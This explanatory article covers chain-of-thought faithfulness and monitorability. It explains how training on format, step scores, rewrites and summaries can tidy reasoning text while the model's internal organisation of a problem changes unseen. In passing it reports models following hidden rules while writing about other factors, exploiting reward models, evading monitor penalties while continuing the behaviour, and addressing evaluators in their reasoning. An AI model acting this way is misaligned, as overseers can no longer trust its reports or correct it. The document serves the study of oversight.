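# Cleaner reasoning steps and hidden changes in how an AI model organises a problem

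## Written reasoning, internal computation and the organisation of a problem

Large language models are programs that write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. On mathematics, programming and other hard problems, recent models usually write out intermediate work between receiving the problem and giving a final answer. Researchers call this text the chain of thought, and *reasoning steps* is a plainer term for it. People read the steps to judge whether to trust an answer, AI companies run automated monitors over them to catch misbehaviour, and some training procedures score them. An *evaluator* does the scoring, and can be a person, a grader model, a reward model (a network that has learned to predict how good an output is) or a program that checks answers.

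All of these uses assume some connection between the text and the computation behind the answer. There usually is one, but it is looser than it appears from the text, and it can change without any visible sign. The steps may become tidier while the model changes how it sets up the problem internally, or while it stops relying on the steps to reach its answer. Distinguishing these cases requires some vocabulary and a rough account of how a model produces text.

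### How a model writes

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which represent each token as a list of numbers and pass it through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every token's list using information from earlier tokens. These lists are the model's *activations*. After the last layer, the model produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks a token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

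Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write this loop as

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

where S₀ is the user's input, Sₖ the text after k rounds, M a single run of the model, and ⊕ the act of joining the new token to the end. The only thing that passes from one run to the next is the text. (In practice the software also stores some activations to save time, but the store contains nothing that the model could not recompute from the tokens.) Their analogy is a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard, whose memory resets every ten seconds and who can add one word to the board each time. Such a person would soon start leaving notes.

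Written reasoning matters because a single run of the model passes through a fixed number of layers. Information moves only up the layers, so a result that emerges near the top can return to the bottom only as a written token. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that any calculation with a long enough series of dependent steps has to pass through the text at some point. This argument applies to standard transformers. Some newer systems do not write strictly token by token. DiffusionGemma, for example, works on a whole block of text at once (*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, 2026).

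### Working memory and report

A written step can be working memory that the model reads back and builds on, or a report of how the answer came about. A partial product in long multiplication is plausibly both, since the later arithmetic uses the number and a reader can see what the model calculated.

A program can depend on what it writes down even when that text doesn't show a reader how the program works. Levy and colleagues describe a program that computes the Catalan numbers, a sequence from counting problems that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Each run reads the numbers so far and appends the next. The program needs the earlier entries to reach 42, but the list does not reveal the formula. A different program could store every number with ten added (11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52) and subtract the ten on reading. It would work just as well, but a reader who took the stored numbers at face value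 would get the sequence wrong.

Levy and colleagues conclude that the steps, read as English, are not a faithful explanation of the model's reasoning. The Catalan example supports only the weaker claim that they can be unfaithful. How often real models depart from the plain meaning of their words is an empirical question. Korbak and colleagues are more hopeful about it because models learn from human writing and so, by default, tend to use intermediate text much as people do. They also distinguish two reasons why a model might write out its reasoning. It may be unable to reach the answer otherwise (necessity), or it may be able to but tend to write the steps anyway (propensity). In the second case, there is a weaker guarantee that the text shows the model's reasoning.

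A model's written steps can leave out something that influenced its answer, even when the model needs those steps to answer correctly. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) gave models difficult medical cases with and without particular facts about the patient. Among cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of the correct diagnosis without written steps, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct responses, and the steps almost never mentioned that influence. Their explanation is that a model may need the text for one part of the task, such as converting laboratory values into familiar units, while another factor affects the answer separately. Showing that a model needed the steps to reach its answer therefore doesn't show that any given influence had to pass through the text.

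### Legible, valid, faithful, consequential

Four words for praising a piece of reasoning are easy to run together.

Text is *legible*, as the term is used here, if a human reader can follow it, whether or not it is correct or describes the real computation. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that others also use this sense, but that Kirchner and colleagues (2024) defined legibility by how well a weak checker can reject bad responses. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) score legibility for a human reader from 0 (gibberish, or the wrong language for the user) to 4 (easy to follow throughout). Confused reasoning that explores wrong paths can still score 4. They separately score coverage, which is whether the text contains all the reasoning a reader would need to reach the same answer.

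Reasoning is *valid* if each step follows from what came before, whoever or whatever produced it. A mathematician can check a proof's validity without knowing that a machine wrote it.

Text is *faithful* if it accurately describes the computation that produced the answer. Faithfulness is the hardest of the four to establish, because nobody can yet read a large model's internal computation completely enough to check the text against it.

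A step is *consequential* if including it measurably changes the probability of the final answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, give this a precise form, borrowed from reinforcement learning. Let V(s) be the probability that the model, continuing from the text s, ends at a particular answer, and let Q(s, a) be the same probability once step a has joined the text. The step's advantage is

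A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

and the step counts as consequential if the advantage exceeds a threshold in either direction; they use 0.1. To estimate these probabilities they restart the model 50 times from each point in the text and count where it ends up. In one geometry problem the model wrote two self-checks that sound nearly alike. A general suspicion about the problem setup left the probability of its eventual answer unchanged. A suspicion about the coordinates of point A uncovered a sign error that the model had made earlier, and raised the probability from about 52% to about 94%.

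A step can be necessary even if it has no advantage. Du and colleagues give the example of a logical expression that a strong model evaluates correctly from any starting point. The line that works out a sub-expression is logically required, but the model would have written it or an equivalent anyway, so its appearance doesn't change the predicted chance of a correct answer.

None of the four properties implies any other, as some small cases show.

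- **Legible only.** A model picks option B because B was correct in the preceding examples. It then writes, in clear English, that Sydney must be Australia's capital because it is the largest city. Anyone can follow this, but the inference fails, the sentence describes nothing that happened, and the choice of B was already certain.
- **Valid only.** A model recalls the answer to a famous problem and writes a correct proof in a letter code that its user cannot read. Every line follows from the last. The proof played no part in the recall and does not affect the answer.
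- **Faithful only.** A model guesses at a multiple-choice question and then writes "I guessed", in Chinese, to a user who reads only English. The statement is true. It contains no argument that could be valid, the user cannot follow it, and it comes too late to matter. Emmons and colleagues make an allowance for confessed guesses in their coverage score, on the ground that such text is transparent about the lack of reasoning.
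- **Consequential only.** Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes work from New York University in 2024 in which strings of dots served effectively in place of readable steps. Dots argue nothing and describe nothing, but in that setting they helped the model to its answer.

People who supervise models often care about something more practical, *monitorability*, which is how well an observer can detect a given property of the model's behaviour from the available evidence, such as its reasoning steps. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, stress that it depends on the monitor as well as the model. For example, a faithful account in French is no use to a monitor that does not understand French. Monitorability also does not require complete faithfulness. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026), the same group imagines a model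 that does long multiplication without ever writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. A monitor that also knows this can fill the gap. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) attributes monitoring failures to one of three causes: the information is missing from the text, it is there in a form the monitor cannot easily understand, or it is stated plainly and the monitor still draws the wrong conclusion.

### What "problem organisation" means

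Each of these terms concerns the text, or the text's relation to an answer or a reader. There is no settled term for the other side, the way a model sets up a problem internally. *Problem organisation* is a working phrase for it, not a standard measure, and no instrument returns a score for it. It stands for the answers to four questions:

1. What does the model represent about the task?
2. Which of those things drive the answer?
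3. By what procedure do they lead to it?
4. When does the answer become fixed?

*Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, a survey by Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), draws a distinction that may be the closest in the literature to the four questions. It separates the hidden state of a problem at a given moment, the written trace, and the solver's belief about that state, and warns that the trace may not accurately reflect either of the other two. The survey offers this as an idealisation and does not assume that models compute this way. The four questions are rougher, but researchers can investigate each of them in a real network and sometimes get an answer.

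In an invented example, a model plays noughts and crosses as O on a board with squares numbered 1 to 9 from the top left. X holds squares 1 and 2, O holds the centre (5), and it is O's turn. The model writes "X has two in the top row, so I must block" and plays square 3, which is the right move. The model could have organised the problem internally in at least three ways when it wrote that sentence.

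| | The model uses the threat | The model matches a line template | The model adds the sentence to a move |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it represent? | That X, specifically, can complete the top row | A line with two occupied squares and one gap, whoever holds them | Which squares are empty |
| What drives the move? | The threat | The gap in the line | The order of the squares |
| By what procedure? | Find the opponent's winning square and occupy it | Fill the gap | Take the lowest-numbered empty square |
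| When does the move become fixed? | Once the model has found the threat, perhaps while writing the sentence | Once the template matches | Before the sentence begins |

The sentence is legible in all three columns, and valid given the rules and a player who wants to avoid losing. It is faithful only in the column where the model chooses its move because of the threat. In the template column it is half right, because the top row mattered but X's ownership of the marks did not. In the last column the model has its move from the start and writes the kind of sentence that usually accompanies such a move, which researchers call performative reasoning.

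Even if the model does use the threat, writing the sentence may or may not affect its move. If the model found the threat before it wrote anything, the sentence is an accurate report with no effect on the move. If the next run finds square 3 only because the model wrote "top row", the sentence also serves as working memory.

A different board, with X on squares 6 and 7 and O on square 8, would distinguish the arrangements. The bottom row has two occupied squares and a gap, but X threatens nothing. The template leads to square 9, the habit of taking the lowest-numbered empty square leads to square 1, and a model that looks for real threats has no reason to block. On the original board, an evaluator could not have told from the move or the sentence which model it was dealing with.

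### Looking at activations

When researchers cannot settle such a question from the text, they turn to the model's activations. They train a *probe*, a small classifier that reads one piece of information from the activations, such as whether X threatens the top row. Training requires labelled examples, so a probe finds only what someone thought to look for. A successful probe shows that the model represents the information, but not whether the model uses it to choose a move.

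A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns, without labels, to rebuild each list of activations from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) classes this approach as unsupervised dictionary learning, in contrast to supervised probes. Each entry, called a *sparse autoencoder feature*, is a direction in the space of activations that often but not always matches a concept a person can name.

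Researchers can test whether a direction affects behaviour by adding it to the activations while the model runs (*steering*) or by removing it (*ablation*). If removing the "X threatens the top row" direction changes the model's move, and removing an unrelated direction of similar size does not, the model's representation of the threat probably helped determine the move.

### Two kinds of shift

The way a model organises a problem can change between training checkpoints or within a single response. A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, saved during training. Two checkpoints may treat the same game board differently because their weights differ. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026), Nagar and Tan traced such a shift in small models trained on Tic-Tac-Toe. Within a response, the weights stay the same, but the text changes, and so do the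 activations that the same word produces.

*Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues, 2026) reports a within-response shift in the model QwQ-32B. The researchers gave the model block-stacking puzzles with disguised vocabulary, in which "pick up" might become "attack". It solved 96% of the ordinary puzzles and 35% of those in one disguised version. Every 200 tokens, the researchers averaged the activations at each action word, subtracted the average over all the actions, and compared the results across different disguises. Over roughly the first 7,000 tokens, the internal encodings of words that played the same role became more similar, regardless of their ordinary English meanings.

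These encodings also had some effect on performance. Kharlapenko and colleagues took vectors from late in successful attempts, called refined vectors here, and mixed them into an early stretch of other attempts. This raised accuracy by up to ten percentage points, though by less on average. Random vectors also helped when added to early layers, perhaps by disrupting the misleading everyday meanings, but from layer 20 onward the refined vectors did better. Subtracting refined vectors lowered accuracy by 2.9% relative to a control with shuffled vectors. When the researchers replaced the model's own encodings with averages taken across disguises, vectors matched to the right action did better than shuffled ones. The effects are modest and come from one model on one kind of puzzle, but they are evidence against the idea that the drift is a mere by-product.

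They then had QwQ's base model, the version from before its reasoning training, process the same text. Its encodings drifted in much the same way, but a little more slowly. A shift within a response is therefore no evidence that training has reorganised anything. To show that training has done so, researchers have to compare checkpoints at the same point in the same text, or otherwise account for the possibility that a later checkpoint writes longer responses.

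The training discussed here is mostly *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. A model attempts a problem many times, an automatic check tests each final answer, and training adjusts the weights to make the successful attempts more likely. The method suits mathematics and programming, where a program can compare a result with a known solution or run the code. In its pure form, it does not score the reasoning steps. Korbak and colleagues observe that training then shapes the steps much as it shapes activations, only through their contribution to a rewarded answer. On the board above, all three versions of the noughts-and-crosses model would receive the same reward. Developers who want more control over the reasoning can add a *process reward model*, which scores individual steps instead of only the final answer. This model still scores text, so it would give the sentence about the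 top row the same score in all three cases.

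## How training makes reasoning steps look cleaner

Pure outcome training doesn't reward readable steps, but developers often want them. They can reward a format or a language, score single steps or the reasoning as a whole, train the model on tidied versions of its own work, or show users a summary instead of the steps. All of these methods act on text, and all except the summaries also change the weights, which the model also uses for the computation nobody sees.

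### From a score to a change in the weights

The basic rule by which reinforcement learning turns a response's score into new weights is the policy-gradient update:

θ ← θ + η · Â · Σₜ ∇ log π(oₜ | q, o₁, …, oₜ₋₁)

- θ is the full set of weights, often billions of numbers. The arrow means that the right-hand side replaces the old values.
- q is the problem, and oₜ is the token at position t in the response. The response includes both the reasoning steps and the final answer.
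- π(oₜ | q, o₁, …, oₜ₋₁) is the probability that the model gave to that token, given everything before it.
- ∇ log π is a list with one entry per weight. Each entry shows how a small increase in that weight would affect the logarithm of the token's probability.
- Σₜ adds up these lists over all the tokens in the response.
- Â, the advantage, is how much better the response scored than expected. If it is positive, the update makes the response more likely, and if it is negative, less likely.
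- η, the learning rate, is a small number that keeps each change small.

A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model attempt the same problem several times and compares the scores:

Âᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the score of attempt i, and std is the standard deviation of the group's scores. If every attempt gets the same score, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Practical versions also limit how far one update can change the probability of any token.

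In the usual form of GRPO, every token in a response has the same advantage, so a calculation that found the answer and a polite aside next to it get equal credit. Training can separate their effects only over many attempts.

The score depends only on the text, but the update can change weights in every layer that produced it. To compute ∇ log π, the software traces each token's probability back through all those layers. When the noughts-and-crosses model is rewarded for writing "X has two in the top row" and playing square 3, the update can strengthen the weights that detect a threat, the weights that match a line template, or the weights that produce this kind of sentence. Which weights change most depends on what was already active in the model, and the evaluator does not control this.

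The overall change to the weights may be simpler than this freedom suggests. In experiments on eight models and seven training algorithms, *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) found that one dominant direction of the weight change was enough to recover over 99% of the improvement in reasoning. The change along that direction also grew almost linearly during training, so early checkpoints could be used to predict later ones. But a simple change to the weights can have complicated effects on the computation, because the model uses those weights for every token.

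### Format and language

The simplest text reward is for format. A program checks that the response has its reasoning between two markers and its answer after them. It does not check the reasoning itself, so nonsense would earn the full format reward. DeepSeek combined a format reward with an answer check to train R1-Zero, the forerunner of its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 (2025). R1-Zero became good at mathematics and programming, but its steps were hard to read and mixed languages.

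For R1 itself, DeepSeek began by fine-tuning on human-friendly examples. Yao, Huang and colleagues, in *Incorporating Self-Rewriting into Large Language Model Reasoning Reinforcement*, attribute readable formats and consistent language to these examples. This kind of fine-tuning rewards the model for giving high probability to each token of a good example, but doesn't score whether the model can do what the example shows. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) discusses models fine-tuned on text full of reflection, which gave better first answers and wrote fluent reflections but did not learn to correct their own errors.

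DeepSeek then added a language-consistency reward, equal to the proportion of words in the reasoning steps that are in the target language. This reward does not depend on whether the steps are true, useful or connected to the answer. DeepSeek reported that the reward slightly reduced performance, but kept it because people preferred the more readable text. *When Models Reason in Your Language* (Qi et al., 2025) similarly reported that making models reason in the user's language improved readability but lowered accuracy.

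If the choice of language affected only how the reasoning looks, a model should be able to switch languages without losing accuracy. The loss may mean that mixing languages helped the model solve problems, for instance because it had learned certain methods mostly from text in one language. It may also mean that the extra reward competes with the answer check for influence over the same training updates. The accuracy figures alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, and both could be true.

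### Scoring each step

Format and language rewards don't penalise mistakes, and neither does an answer check if the mistake happens to lead to the right answer. For example, a model might simplify 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the two sixes, an invalid method that happens to work here. The main argument for using a process reward model is that it can give such a step a low score. It can also show where a long solution first went wrong, which a single score at the end cannot.

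The best-known early evidence is *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), by Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI. They collected about 800,000 human labels for individual steps in model-written solutions to mathematics problems, and trained a reward model on them. When this reward model picked one of many solutions to each problem, its pick was correct 78% of the time, compared with 72% for a reward model trained only on final answers. Lightman and colleagues used the scores only to select among existing solutions, not to train the model that wrote them.

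In *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained three small models with an answer check alone, then again with added step scores from a process reward model called ReasonFlux-PRM-7B. Average accuracy rose in every case, though sometimes only slightly. On mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved from 20.4% to 23.2%, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 44.0% to 44.5%. On science and general reasoning, both models gained about two percentage points each.

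DeepSeek had less success with process reward models, and listed them among the approaches that did not work for R1. It was hard to tell where one step ended and the next began, and to label steps reliably. The model being trained also learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

Even a perfect process reward model would score only whether a step is valid, not whether the model used it to reach the answer.

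### Scoring the reasoning as a whole

A solution can consist entirely of correct steps and still be a mess. It may reopen questions it has already settled, or check the same sum five times. Zhang and colleagues wanted a reward for the overall quality of the reasoning, which they define with what they call the ME² principle. It covers two levels, the whole structure (macro) and the single step (micro), and asks at each level about efficiency and effectiveness:

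| | Efficiency | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Whole structure | No needless branches, restarts or repeated checks | A coherent line of argument that stays on the problem |
| Single step | Concise, with little repetition or hedging | Locally correct and consistent |

Their method first splits the text into steps and uses a language model to identify which earlier steps each one builds on, producing a graph in which lines of reasoning can branch and merge. An automated judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, then compares two solutions to the same problem. It judges the structure from summaries of the graph and the steps from the main path to the answer. The researchers ran each comparison in both orders and kept only the preferences that stayed the same.

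The Thinking Reward Model, an 8-billion-parameter network that gives a set of reasoning steps a single score, was trained on about 103,000 of these comparisons. Training used the Bradley–Terry loss, which treats the difference between two scores as a prediction of which solution the judge preferred. All the solutions had correct final answers, so the reward model had to learn what distinguishes one correct solution from another.

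Zhang and colleagues first used the reward model to select answers. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, Qwen3-8B got 44.7% of problems right with one attempt each. When the reward model chose the best of 16 attempts, accuracy rose to 64.0%. The reward model's quality scores could therefore help to avoid wrong answers, even though it had been trained without any. This suggests that tidy reasoning was evidence of correctness here, at least when the model wasn't being trained to produce it.

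To use the score in training, they combined it with the answer check:

r = r_v · (1 − α + α · sigmoid(r_t))

The answer check r_v is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, r_t is the thinking reward, and the sigmoid function maps r_t to a value between 0 and 1. With α set to 0.2, a wrong answer always scores 0, however good its reasoning looks, and a correct one scores between 0.8 and 1 depending on the quality of the reasoning.

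The quality reward is small, but it can have a large effect because GRPO compares scores within a group. Suppose two of four attempts are wrong and score 0, and the other two score 0.95 and 0.85. The advantages are then about +1.1 and +0.9 for the correct attempts and −1 for the wrong ones, so they depend mostly on correctness. If all four are correct, with two at 0.95 and two at 0.85, the advantages are +1 and −1. Training now discourages the less tidy correct solutions about as strongly as it discouraged the wrong ones in the mixed group. On problems that the model gets right on every attempt, quality of presentation is the only training signal, however small α is.

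The trained models got more answers right than models trained on the answer check alone. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average score rose from 27.9% to 31.8% on science and general reasoning, and from 20.4% to 24.2% on mathematics. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 3.2 and 2.0 percentage points, respectively. These averages were also higher than with ReasonFlux, although ReasonFlux did better on some individual tests.

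The evidence that the reasoning itself improved is weaker. Zhang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.2 compare the trained models' steps using the same four criteria, and it preferred those from models trained with the thinking reward. But DeepSeek-V3.2 had also used these criteria to produce the preferences from which the reward model learned. This result confirms that training achieved its target, but it doesn't show whether a human mathematician would find the steps clearer or whether the models solve the problems differently internally.

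When Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on the answer check alone, without any quality score, its thinking-reward score still rose at first, then levelled off. Some tidying seems to come with learning to get answers right. This fits evidence that formatting features are among the first to grow inside a model. Some newer rewards for reasoning aim for steps that carry information about the answer, not for tidiness.

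### Training on rewritten reasoning

Yao and colleagues had the model edit its own reasoning, using a method called self-rewriting. The model first makes four attempts at a problem. If any attempt fails, training continues as usual with four more attempts. If all four succeed, the model receives its reasoning back with an instruction to make it more organised, coherent and accurate while keeping the core ideas. It then writes a final answer based on each edited version.

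For such a problem, an edited version that leads to a correct answer scores 1, while the original attempts score 0 because they are unedited, even though they were correct too. No evaluator checks that the edit is clearer or that it still describes how the model first found the answer. The instruction includes no request for brevity, but the typical edit was about half as long as the original, and around one in ten was longer.

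Yao and colleagues tested the result on mathematics, science, logic and general knowledge. DeepSeek-V3 checked the reasoning for dwelling on trivia, skipping hard parts, repetition and disorder, and gave higher scores when it found fewer of these faults.

| Model | Accuracy before and after | Change in length | Judge's score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 66.9% → 66.2% | −35% | 65.4 → 73.5 |
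| Qwen3-4B | 76.1% → 76.5% | −45% | 67.1 → 77.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.2% → 78.8% | −46% | 72.1 → 79.3 |

The text changes a lot with only small gains or losses in accuracy, which is useful for anyone who pays for tokens or has to read them. But as training continued, the steps became still shorter and accuracy began to fall. Restricting the edits to mastered problems also seems to have helped, since Qwen3-8B ended slightly below its original accuracy when Yao and colleagues chose problems for rewriting at random.

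The editor sees the finished solution and can leave out the dead ends, but after training, the model has to produce the edited kind of text from the problem alone. Anything useful that the longer draft did must now happen in the shorter text or in the activations, unless the model can do without it. The draft may have been mostly repetition, in which case nothing is lost, or some of the apparent repetition may have been working memory that the model has had to replace. Accuracy, length and a judge's opinion of the prose can't distinguish these possibilities.

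### Text that accompanies success

Reinforcement learning can preserve useless text as well as remove it. The essay *Vestigial reasoning in RL* argues that many patterns in a model's reasoning are vestigial, meaning that they were once associated with high reward and remain although they contribute nothing to the answer.

A simplified case shows why this can happen. Take one problem, and suppose that an update can raise or lower the probability of each possible response separately. Let p be the share of responses with some trait, such as the phrase "let me double-check". Let R₁ be the average reward of responses with the trait, and R₀ the average without it. For a small update of size η,

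change in p ≈ η · p(1 − p) · (R₁ − R₀)

If 30% of responses contain the phrase and their average reward is 0.6, against 0.5 for the rest, the phrase becomes more common. The phrase may have led the model to catch errors, or the model may tend to write it once it has already found a good method. The formula has no term for which of these happened. Under the formula, a trait that never occurs (p = 0) also cannot become more common, however useful it would be. Real networks are more complicated, because strengthening one response changes the probabilities of many others that use the same weights.

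*Vestigial reasoning in RL* draws on an experiment by Andy Arditi and colleagues, in which a model assessed loan applications and earned rewards for following a hidden rule, such as approving Canadians and rejecting Americans. The model learned the rule, but its written reasoning discussed other matters. It followed the rule in 99.5% of cases when it could write its reasoning first, and in 73.6% when the researchers forced it to begin with its recommendation. The figure was 81.3% when the prompt no longer asked for analysis.

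The essay concludes that the written reasoning is vestigial and attributes the drop to the unfamiliar format. A better-matched prompt gained almost eight points, which gives that explanation some support. But if guessing would score about 50%, the forced answers kept only between a half and two-thirds of the model's advantage over guessing. Some of the lost advantage may have depended on the text. The essay mentions that a model could write some indicator when an applicant is Canadian and look back at it when deciding. The experiment shows that the model could often manage without its written steps, but it doesn't rule out that the model used them when they were there.

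Other versions of the loan task had rules about income or other attributes. After training, the model mentioned the relevant attribute more often in some versions and less often in others, depending on whether using the attribute had tended to accompany correct decisions at the start. When the rule was to approve applicants with a positive net income, ordinary financial reasoning led to rewards and became more common. When the rule was to approve those with a negative net income, ordinary reasoning about income led to the wrong decision, so text that ignored income or played it down earned more reward and became more common. The model ended up following a rule about income while writing about something else, though no evaluator had asked it to hide anything.

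One reader of the essay objected that a length penalty would remove most of this unnecessary text. The author largely agreed, but expected a penalty on the loan task to eliminate written reasoning entirely, and warned that it could encourage models to pack reasoning into fewer, less readable tokens. In Yao and colleagues' comparisons, one simple length penalty shortened Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 33% with no change in average accuracy. However, the model that produced the shorter reasoning had been trained further, so this doesn't prove that a third of the original model's reasoning contributed nothing.

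*Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* supports the view that training selects among reasoning patterns. It found that each pattern's success rate stayed fairly stable during reinforcement learning, while the mix of patterns changed. Changing the mix can raise accuracy a lot even if the model gets no better at any one pattern. For example, if one pattern succeeds 80% of the time and another 40%, going from using them equally to using the better one nine times in ten raises overall accuracy from 60% to 76%.

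Arguments about which traits training selects have mostly been qualitative. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), published on 3 December with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a formal framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework quantifies the training pressures behind a change in how often a model shows a trait. The paper tests it on several reinforcement-learning pipelines and focuses mainly on misaligned behaviour. If developers know which pressure makes an unwanted trait more common, they can change that pressure instead of only correcting the resulting behaviour. The same approach would suit stylistic habits. If self-checks became more common after training, a developer would want to know whether they spread because they caught errors, because a quality score favoured them, or because they happened to appear in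 good solutions.

Penalising suspicious reasoning during training has made the reasoning text cleaner without stopping the underlying behaviour. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) give the same general warning about penalties based on automated monitors in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*.

Training doesn't always make the steps cleaner. OpenAI found that by the end of reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, a model sometimes wrote elaborate reasoning about how it was being tested or scored. In some scenarios, this made it hard for readers to answer even a simple question, such as whether the model thought it was in an evaluation. Rewards for correct answers don't ensure that reasoning stays readable, and on some tasks they may make it less so.

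### Summaries in place of the steps

Many people never see the reasoning steps that this training shapes. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, it hid the raw chain of thought and showed users a summary written by a model. Other companies have since done much the same.

A summary can make reasoning look cleaner without any change to the model that did the reasoning. It leaves out false starts and repeated checks, and turns the rest into orderly prose. If a company improves its summariser, users may think the model now reasons more clearly, even though the raw steps haven't changed. If the raw steps leave out the rule that decided a loan application, even an accurate summary will leave it out, and the summariser can leave out other things too.

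Outside testers sometimes get more access, within limits. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* reports that Apollo staff had three days with a near-final version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and could see the chain of thought on two of those days.

A model can also write its raw steps for an audience. When Apollo Research tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026 and asked whether it was in an evaluation, the model wrote "hello evaluators reading my chain-of-thought" in its reasoning. It then reasoned about being honest both there and in its final output.

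## Why the same steps can come from differently organised models

People who score reasoning steps usually want to know more than whether the text is good. They want to know whether the model deals with this kind of problem properly, because that would be a reason to trust it on the next one. A good score gives them less than they might expect:

1. Many different internal computations can produce the same text.
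2. An evaluator that sees only the text gives the same text the same score, whichever computation produced it.
3. A good score therefore cannot show which of those computations took place.

Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits several explanations equally well. It matters for training as well as for trust, because the policy-gradient update uses the same scores.

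The premise about evaluators is true almost by definition, but the premise about computations needs evidence. It is interesting only if ordinary training produces networks that write the same text but represent different things, or use what they represent in a different procedure. Shuffling the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, rearranges the weights and leaves the output identical, but this makes the premise true only in a trivial sense, because the shuffled network still organises the problem in the same way.

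Even then, good steps are not worthless as evidence. Suppose a reader is unsure whether a model organises a problem in way A or in way B. By Bayes' rule,

P(A | text) / P(B | text) = P(A) / P(B) × P(text | A) / P(text | B)

If A and B would produce the text equally often, the last fraction is 1, and reading the text doesn't change the reader's odds. If B would produce it less often, the text favours A. A page of correct algebra is strong evidence against blind guessing, because guessing hardly ever produces one, but it doesn't help a reader choose between two methods that would produce it equally often.

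The argument fails when a test makes the computations give different outputs. The test may be a new input, like the noughts-and-crosses board on which X threatened nothing, or an intervention on the network itself. A new problem may separate two models that have agreed only on the problems tried so far, but if they agree on every possible input, researchers have to change something inside the models. In *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II*, Thomas (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that different internal mechanisms can respond identically to every intervention on the variables an observer can see, so researchers have to intervene on the mechanisms themselves to tell them apart.

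### Adding 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives a well-known example. It traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an old, lightweight commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, adds 36 and 59. Later models may add differently.

The researchers trained a more readable stand-in for the model's neurons, with 30 million features similar to those of a sparse autoencoder. For a given prompt, they diagrammed which features influenced which others, keeping only the most important connections. They then tested the diagrams by suppressing or swapping features in the original model.

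For 36 + 59, they found two paths running in parallel:

- One path estimates the size of the answer. A feature for adding something near 57 feeds into a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which feeds into a feature for sums near 92.
- The other path finds the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 feed into a feature for adding such a pair, which feeds into a feature for sums ending in 5.

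The model answers 95 because that is the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools of adding the ones to get 15, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. They also traced the answer in that conversation and found the same two paths.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to two separate kinds of learning. The model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learned to do them through whatever weight changes made its predictions more accurate, and those changes didn't have to produce the textbook method.

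The explanation is legible and valid, but it is not faithful. The model wrote it after giving the answer, so this case doesn't show that steps written beforehand would be equally unfaithful. If the model had written "carry the 1" before answering, it could have used the words as working memory.

An intervention could in principle separate the two methods, but only if they would then give different answers. In one experiment, the model had to complete an academic citation whose year depended on the same kind of addition. When the researchers replaced the features for adding 6 and 9 with those for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This confirms that the features help determine the last digit. But it doesn't rule out carrying, because 9 + 9 carries a 1, just as 6 + 9 does, so the school method would also give 1998.

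A swap that removes the carry would distinguish the two kinds of model better. Suppose researchers replaced the features for adding 6 and 9 in the original sum with features for adding 6 and 0. A model that carries would answer 86, while one that combines "near 92" with "ends in 6" would answer 96.

The researchers got satisfying insight from the tracing method on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published their successes. Even in those cases, the diagrams show a small part of what the model does. The published cases are enough to show that a model can correctly describe one method while using another, but not how often this happens.

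A model can also use more than one method on the same question. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Haiku internally went from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, but it also used a shortcut. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered Sacramento, so the two-step route did affect the answer.

### The clock and the pizza

Claude 3.5 Haiku is too large for anyone to write out its whole procedure. Researchers can get closer with a tiny network that does only one task. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained such networks on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, in which 10 + 3 = 1 because the count starts again after 12. Their networks used 59 numbers instead of 12, which makes only 3,481 possible questions. If two networks answer all of them correctly, researchers can't tell the networks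 apart by their answers.

Two of the procedures begin the same way. The network places each number a on a circle, at the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/59 and k is a whole number. If k is 1, the numbers go round the circle in order. Larger values of k spread neighbouring numbers further apart.

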